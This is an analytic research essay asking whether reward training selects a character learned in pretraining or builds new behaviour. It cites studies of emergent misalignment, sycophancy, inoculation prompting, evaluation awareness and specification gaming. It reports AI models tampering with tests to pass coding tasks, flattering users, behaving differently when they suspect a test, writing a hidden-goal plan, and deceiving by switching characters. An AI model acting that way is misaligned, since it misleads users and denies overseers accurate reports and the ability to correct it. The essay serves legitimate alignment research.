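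The rebound experiments also mostly used supplied answers, while reinforcement learning rewards answers the model writes itself. Training on a model's own answers, known as on-policy training, tends to keep the model near its starting point, so later training may have less to undo. It can also reward many wordings of the same good behaviour, which should weaken the rebound. However, reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers less varied, which would strengthen the rebound.

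The Kyoto flip rates offer little help here, because SFT and DPO both used supplied answers and ran at different learning rates.

Breadth has the most direct support, since varied refusals lasted longer than a fixed one even when the later training was on general instructions. But that experiment varied only the answers to a single kind of request, while the OpenAI study varied the traits and the situations. Breadth of situations could limit the spread of damage for a different reason. If a model has been rewarded for honesty in law, teaching and engineering, bad medical advice would contradict only part of what it has learned.

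The OpenAI team also trained a model whose trait conversations all concerned health, and it improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Repeating the harmful fine-tuning on that model would show whether persistence requires broad training or only training whose effects generalise. Researchers could distinguish between the other two explanations by training copies of one model on the same conversations, some with SFT and some with reinforcement learning, stopping them at equal scores, and then giving them all the same further training. They would also need a copy given an equal amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, and a second test on harmless data.

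## Does reward training select a learned character or create new behaviour?

Training a model on bad medical advice makes it misbehave in unrelated fields. One explanation is that the training changes which sort of speaker the model imitates. A person who knowingly gives dangerous medical advice is probably dishonest about other things too, so a model that has learned to write like such a person will also write lies on other subjects.

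In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend this explanation to most of what an AI assistant does. They argue that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and the AI systems in stories, and that post-training then elicits and refines one persona, which they call the Assistant. They distinguish the network, which can write lines for any character, from the Assistant, the character it writes for in a chat. On this view, one can predict an AI assistant's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do.

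If reward training selects a character the model has already learned, then training against flattery mostly makes a flattering character appear less often, and the network can still play it. The rival view is that reward training can create behaviour that no author in the training data displayed. In that case, the characters in the pretraining data would be a poor guide to how a heavily trained model behaves.

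### Earlier versions of the idea

Marks and colleagues do not present the basic idea as new. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus compared a language model to a law of physics, which governs the motion of all objects alike. Similarly, a good predictor can write the words of a hero or a villain, and the prediction objective does not commit it to either character's goals.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) asked whether this picture still holds after RLHF. According to their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", the trained model still predicts text, but as if a permanent prompt indicated that its answers would score highly. They called the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and described two ways it could be wrong.

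Suppose the model at first answers by modelling a helpful person in detail. Most of that detail isn't needed to earn reward, so training could remove the simulated person and keep only the machinery for working out how to reach a goal, which the model would then use directly. Training could also produce a model with a simple goal and the ability to work out what earns reward, if these take up less of the network than a precise description of the right helpful person. Hubinger and colleagues think the hypothesis is more likely to hold if a model's starting point strongly affects the result of training. Mixing in pretraining data or adding a KL penalty should also help the model remain a general predictor.

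The Bayesian reading of the penalty showed that the optimum of the RLHF objective is a conditioned version of the reference policy. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) distinguishes this mathematical fact from the stronger claim that policies trained in practice are best seen as conditional models.

### Choosing a character and changing one

Even at the exact optimum, reward does more than choose among characters. Write the starting policy as a mixture in which character $k$ has weight $P(k \mid x)$ and answers according to $\pi_k$. Putting the mixture into the closed-form optimum gives

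$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \sum_k \underbrace{\frac{P(k \mid x)\, Z_k(x)}{Z(x)}}_{\text{new weight}} \; \underbrace{\frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_k(x)}}_{\text{changed character}}, \qquad Z_k(x) = \sum_y \pi_k(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Characters whose answers score well gain weight. Each character's own answers also shift towards the high-scoring ones.

Suppose a base model answers a hard mathematics question half the time as a mathematician, who gives a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, and half the time as a layperson, who does so once in a million. A correct proof earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum raises the mathematician's weight from 50% to 96% and the mathematician's success rate from 0.1% to 96%. The second change matters far more, because if training could change only the weights, the model could never succeed more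 than 0.1% of the time.

The optimal policy in this example is a conditioned version of the old one, yet no author in the data was as reliable. "Selection" in the sense of reweighting answers can therefore produce behaviour that no author displayed. Marks and colleagues partly allow for this, since they say that post-training refines the Assistant as well as eliciting it. But the more refinement they allow for, the less we can infer about the result from the original characters.

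The account leads to a more definite prediction about how traits change together. Suppose flattering characters produce 60% of a model's answers, both to the café prompt and to requests for feedback on poems. If they overpraise bad poems 80% of the time and frank characters do so 20% of the time, the model overpraises 56% of bad poems. If training on business plans alone cuts the flatterers' share to 10% on all prompts, the figure for poems falls to 26%. If the training only taught the model a new way to answer business questions, the figure for poems could stay at 56%.

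### The evidence for selection

The strongest evidence comes from cases where training a model on one behaviour also produces another. Training a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests can lead it to express a wish to harm people, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Training a model to use archaic names for birds can lead it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century. Neither set of training examples includes the second behaviour, but in both cases people who show the first behaviour are more likely than other people to show the second.

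Statements about a character can have a similar effect. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, though its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. *Alignment Pretraining* and *Teaching Claude Why* report effects of fiction about well-behaved AIs that fit the same pattern.

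Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that developers had no apparent reason to reward. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Reward training seems unlikely to have produced that goal.

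Some evidence comes from activity inside the networks. Wang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, and found a pattern of activity they could adjust to strengthen or weaken the misconduct. The same pattern appears when a model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the network's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

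*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers could read emotional content from the activity of base models as accurately as from that of instruction-tuned ones, and interpreted this as support for the persona selection model. This is weaker evidence than the experiment on GPT-4o, which changed the model's activity and observed the effect on its behaviour. A classifier shows only that the information is present, and almost any theory would predict that a model keeps most of what it knew about emotions during instruction tuning.

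Marks and colleagues also caution that patterns inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers will find mostly inherited patterns whatever the true proportion. In one comparison of base and post-trained models, under 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained model. These features often concerned refusals, false information or questions about the model's own emotions, so a small share of new features could still matter for safety.

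Most of these experiments used prompts, documents or supplied examples. Unlike a reward, these directly show the model how someone writes. The evidence that training selects a learned character is therefore stronger for SFT than for reinforcement learning, where the two views differ most.

### Growth of sycophancy

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within four days because the model agreed with users even when they were plainly wrong. OpenAI confirmed that training had accidentally made the model sycophantic.

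Selection easily explains why reward training increases sycophancy, because web text contains a lot of flattery for a model to learn from. Researchers found a pattern of activity in a Claude model that increases when the model reads human flattery in ordinary text. When they strengthened this activity, the Assistant gave more flattering responses. So the model had already learned what it needed to play a flatterer before reward training. The experiment doesn't show that reward training increases sycophancy by strengthening the same activity.

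The reward can also explain the growth in flattery without assuming that training selects a character. If judges choose the more flattering of two answers 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is only 0.2 points. At $\beta = 0.05$, that gap multiplies the odds of flattery by 55 at the optimum. A model that started by flattering 60% of the time would end at about 99%. If the reward model learns the gap accurately and training reaches the optimum, a slight preference for flattery among judges is therefore enough to produce the growth.

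Both views predict more flattery, so a rise in flattery alone can't distinguish them, but other changes in behaviour can help. If training selected the character of an eager-to-please person, the model should also make promises it can't keep and avoid giving bad news, even on topics where judges never rewarded this. Those traits need not appear if training built a narrower habit of agreeing with whatever the user has just written.

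One reader of *The Persona Selection Model* suggested that some of GPT-4o's ways of holding users' attention may have no counterpart in the pretraining data. Marks and colleagues describe a mechanism that could produce such a result, which they call a router. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to identify which character a given user responds to and switch to that one. Reward training would then have added the switching, but the model would still be using characters it learned in pretraining, none of which aims to maximise engagement.

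### Loss of variety

Preference training can also make a model's answers more alike. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a post critical of relying on characters for safety, explains this by comparing the model to a group of traders who bet on the next token. In this analogy, post-training transfers money from all the other traders to those who bet on the Assistant, so the model loses its ability to write in other voices.

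Current models can still write in voices other than the assistant's, so at least some of the narrowing from post-training depends on the chat format. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, and it continued the text as part of a programming notebook, much as a base model might. They report that post-trained models generally behave like base models when the text is not a chat.

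Within chats, a little information theory limits how much of the narrowing can come from choosing a character. Let $H(Y)$ be the entropy of the model's answers, $H(Y \mid K)$ the average entropy once the character $K$ is fixed, and $I(Y;K)$ the information that an answer gives about which character wrote it. Then

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid K) + I(Y;K), \qquad I(Y;K) \le \ln N$$

where $N$ is the number of characters. With 100 equally likely characters, fixing one removes at most 4.6 nats on average. A 300-token answer with one nat of entropy per token has 300 nats in total. If training brings that down to 100 nats, choosing a typical character can't account for most of the loss.

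A reward that favours particular answers more easily explains why a model would answer a question in nearly the same words every time. Training might instead have selected an unusually repetitive character, but few people repeat themselves that closely. In the extreme case, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse, the best policy without a penalty gives only its highest-scoring answer.

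### Cheating, and the effect of permission

Training can also reward a model for cheating, for example when it gets a coding task marked as correct by tampering with the tests. On the selection view, this should make the Assistant more dishonest in other situations too, because a coder who cheats unasked is more likely to be dishonest in general.

The same reasoning suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers add a line to the training prompts that requests the bad behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. If the prompt asks for cheating, then cheating shows only that the Assistant follows instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. In training on insecure code, inoculation prompting kept the bad behaviour from spreading to broader misconduct, even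 though the code in the training answers was unchanged.

Wichers and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) offers an explanation that doesn't rely on learned characters. It assumes that training ends with the behaviour that best fits the rewards or labels. If the added instruction already produces that behaviour, training has little left to change. Consistent with this, the paper finds that instructions that elicit more of the bad behaviour before training leave less of it afterwards, so developers can compare instructions without training a model with each one.

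An example using log-odds shows how this could work. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its answers without an added instruction. Suppose also that training continues until it cheats in 99% of its answers to the training prompts, and that the change in log-odds carries over fully to prompts without the instruction.

| Cheating on training prompts before training | Change in log-odds during training | Cheating afterwards without the instruction |
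|---|---|---|
| 10% (no instruction added) | 6.8 | 99% |
| 50% | 4.6 | 92% |
| 95% | 1.7 | 37% |
| 98% | 0.7 | 18% |

Real training won't transfer so neatly, and the table covers only cheating. But if misconduct elsewhere grows with the change in log-odds, a strong instruction would limit that misconduct too, regardless of which character the Assistant is supposed to be.

Results in a separate paper by Tan and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), complicate both explanations. In the insecure-code experiment, instructions that mentioned malice prevented almost all the broader misconduct, while instructions that mentioned only being evil worked less well. After training with the inoculating instruction, the prompt "You write secure code" could still bring the misconduct back. That prompt describes an honest coder, so on the selection view it should produce good conduct. The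 result surprised Tan and colleagues, and it suggests that training had tied the misconduct partly to the topic of code security rather than to a kind of person.

The model can also still produce the unwanted behaviour after inoculation. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a version with a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. The method makes the unwanted behaviour leak less into ordinary use, but the model still produces it on explicit request. The researchers could restrict it further by tying it largely to a password. Under the four tests used here, inoculation counts as reshaping a behaviour because it changes what triggers it.

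Counting how often a model cheats before and after reinforcement learning won't settle which account is right. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this comparison for four pairs of open-weight models. (Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.) The paper also finds a weak tendency for models to exploit tasks more when they reason for longer, though models differ widely. Longer reasoning could give a dishonest character more time to find a loophole, or it could improve the search for any behaviour that scores well.

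### Models that recognise tests

Some models write in their reasoning that they may be taking part in a test. The study of specification gaming found this in frontier models at an extremely low rate. Models may recognise tests more often than this, since they can do so without mentioning it.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) finds that larger models are better at distinguishing tests from ordinary use, with the ability growing as a power law in model size. The models compared had all been through post-training, so the trend doesn't isolate what pretraining contributed and doesn't rule out a special role for reward.

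Fiction and research papers about AI often describe an AI that suspects it is being tested, so a model could learn to play that character. Hua and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can learn such behaviour from documents. They trained a Llama Nemotron model on text that described it as adding a certain kind of annotation to its code only when it was being evaluated. The model then added these annotations when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

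Reward offers another explanation for the same behaviour. If a hidden program scores every answer, a model that works out what the program checks will tend to score higher, and training will strengthen that habit whether or not any character in the data had it. A rise in test recognition during reinforcement learning would fit either this explanation or a shift towards a suspicious character. Researchers could help distinguish the two by checking whether the model had also picked up that character's other habits, such as resentment of its testers.

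### Agency outside the character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of a model's goal-directed behaviour comes from the Assistant. At one extreme, the network only runs a simulation, like an operating system running a program, and the characters have all the goals. At the other, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them. People who hold that view often draw the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. The router view lies between these extremes. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out that training a good character may be most of what safety requires in the operating-system case, but would not be enough in the shoggoth case.

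The researchers tested for such goals with an invented coin flip. A user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one task if the coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. The model tends to choose the first task and avoid the second. The user then starts to announce the result, and the researchers had the model write the rest of the message. In one example it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, the post-trained model strongly favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, whereas its base model gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

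The user is a different character from the Assistant, so we would not expect a pure simulation of the user to favour the Assistant's tastes. Marks and colleagues conclude that a post-trained model is not purely a predictor. But a hidden agent is not needed to explain the result, since the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters the model writes. Either way, post-training changed more than which character speaks in the Assistant's turns.

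They expect post-training to reuse characters the model has already learned, partly because it may teach little that is fundamentally new. The evidence they cite is mixed. Models have struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small models fine-tuned on chess puzzles seem to have learned the skill from scratch.

They put more weight on convenience, the argument that adapting an existing character is simpler than building a new agent, much as evolution adapted one forelimb into both wings and flippers. Pretraining has already taught the network to imitate people who pursue goals in many situations, and post-training mostly trains it for the kind of conversation that a helpful person could have. The argument weakens as training moves to tasks that no person does. Their examples include reading industrial sensors and running machinery in hundreds of places at once.

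### Whether characters hold as reinforcement learning grows

Critics expect that weakening. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model as roughly true of current systems but argues that it will fail for much more capable ones. The pretraining data contains no real superintelligence, so if reinforcement learning makes a model that capable, it must extrapolate how its character would act with knowledge and options that no person has had. The post argues that training on mathematics and code won't extend the character's values in the way people would extend their own.

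In a comment, the post's author suggests a mechanism. Sampling produces some reasoning that is better than usual, and reward strengthens whatever produced it. If the circuits that imitate ordinary people contribute less to the best samples, each round of training will weaken them a little compared with other circuits. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

One reply is that the best samples still come from the original character. Reinforcement learning then makes that character's best answers more common, as in the example of the mathematician, and the trained model may stay close to the original character. This is plausible as long as the character might have written every rewarded step. But after many rounds, the model samples from a policy that training has already changed, so a long run can end with answers the original character would almost never have given.

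Other readers replied that a model's values needn't change as its ability grows. If training has strengthened honest motives throughout, there is no obvious point at which the model would drop them and base its behaviour on how a superintelligence would act. The post describes how a character could still guide a capable system, using the example of a robot that finds a baby in its way while fetching coffee. A kind character makes the model less likely to think of kicking the baby aside, and more likely to reject the idea if it does come up. Reward for finishing tasks could weaken either safeguard, depending on what the tasks penalise.

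Under enough reward pressure, a model's written reasoning can become harder for people to read and a worse guide to how it reached its answer. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that the reasoning should stay human-like if training only chose among human-like characters. The post suggests that reinforcement learning may look like selection only when it is weak, but doesn't measure where the change occurs.

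Unreadable reasoning would be good evidence, though limited in scope, that reward training had created new behaviour. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their account makes any prediction about such reasoning, because a model may treat it as working notes rather than as the Assistant's thoughts. If so, the reasoning could be strange while the final answer still showed a familiar character.

The amount of information in a reward is also consistent with both selecting a learned character and creating new behaviour. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, while a pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. Selecting one of a million characters takes only 20 bits, which even a short training run could supply. But a run of a million answers can supply up to a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is enough to specify a lot of new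 behaviour.

In *Persona selection model*, its summary of the post, Anthropic says it is less confident that the account will hold as post-training grows. Marks and colleagues had the intuition that the account did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training expanded a great deal.

### Selection by behaviour

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "selection" differently, to mean that training strengthens patterns inside the model to the extent that they cause rewarded behaviour. On this account, familiar characters start out stronger because of pretraining, but a pattern with no human counterpart can overtake them if the behaviour it causes gets more reward.

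A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that several motives can produce the same behaviour in training but very different behaviour later. A model might solve a problem honestly because its character is honest or because a checker would catch a false answer. While the checker works, both motives earn the same reward. The account leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives, a limitation acknowledged in the follow-up.

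Varied training could favour either reward seeking or a good character. According to a comment on *Physics of RL*, reinforcement learning in many environments may favour general patterns such as seeking reward, because a lesson learned in one environment then helps in the others. But a good character is also a general pattern. The broad improvement that followed OpenAI's reinforcement learning on beneficial traits is equally consistent with a good character and with a general habit of doing whatever graders of good conduct tend to reward.

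### Can selection explain any result?

In a discussion of *The Persona Selection Model*, one critic argued that its supporters could have explained the opposite findings just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory would also have seemed right if training on such code had left models kind.

One author replied that the examples don't look like ordinary carelessness. He estimated that about one in six makes a file open to every user of the computer, although nobody asked for this. He added that the theory requires only that malice become more common, and that broadly malicious answers remain rare even in the affected models.

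A calculation supports parts of both arguments. Suppose that before fine-tuning, 98% of the model's coder characters are competent, 1.9% are careless and 0.1% are malicious, and that they write insecure code 1%, 30% and 90% of the time, respectively. By Bayes' rule, one insecure example raises the malicious share from 0.1% to 5.5%, and ten raise it above 99.9%. If careless coders also write insecure code 90% of the time, ten examples raise the malicious share only to 5%.

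Malice becomes more common in both cases, as the author's reply requires, so the theory does predict the direction of the change. But it hardly predicts the size, because the predicted amount runs from slight to almost total, depending on a number nobody has measured. The bird names are better evidence for the theory, as the critic largely conceded, because few people today use nineteenth-century names for birds.

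Marks and colleagues' treatment of awkward cases is more open to the objection. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, denied it in its answer and then apologised. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to play a consistent character and failing. They also attribute the effect of strange strings of text that defeat safety training to faults in the simulation. Both explanations may be correct, but if unhuman behaviour always counts as a failure to play the character, no behaviour could show that the network has stopped playing one.

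### Where the two views predict different results

Researchers could meet the objection by stating predictions in advance. They would prompt a base model to write in the voices of many different people and measure which traits go together, such as bluntness about business plans and rudeness about poems. Then they would reward one trait and see whether the others change by the predicted amounts. If reward selects a learned character, the traits that usually accompany the rewarded one should change most, whereas if it builds a new habit, behaviour should change most on tasks that resemble the rewarded ones.

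Cheating allows a sharper test, because permission to cheat can be varied separately from how often the prompt makes the model cheat. One training prompt could permit cheating in words that don't make the model cheat more often. Another could include earlier examples of unrequested cheating, which would make cheating common without making it acceptable. If the selection view is right, only the permission should prevent broader misconduct. If inoculation works by leaving training less to change, only the examples should.

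A lie detector could help distinguish a model that plays a dishonest character from one that has a router, which switches between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write as Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know. One reader proposed training a detector on cases where a character lies and applying it to both kinds of model. The detector should respond to the lying Alice, but if it misses the switch to Bob, the model as a whole has deceived the user without any character telling a lie.

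Testing the effect of scale requires a long reinforcement learning run with regular checkpoints. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), which studies how post-training affects a model's response to assigned personas, is a suitable starting point. It trains copies of one instruction-tuned model by SFT, distillation and reinforcement learning with matched budgets. Repeating the coin flip and the trait predictions at each checkpoint would show whether characters become a worse guide to behaviour as reward training continues, and whether the same amount of SFT has the same effect.
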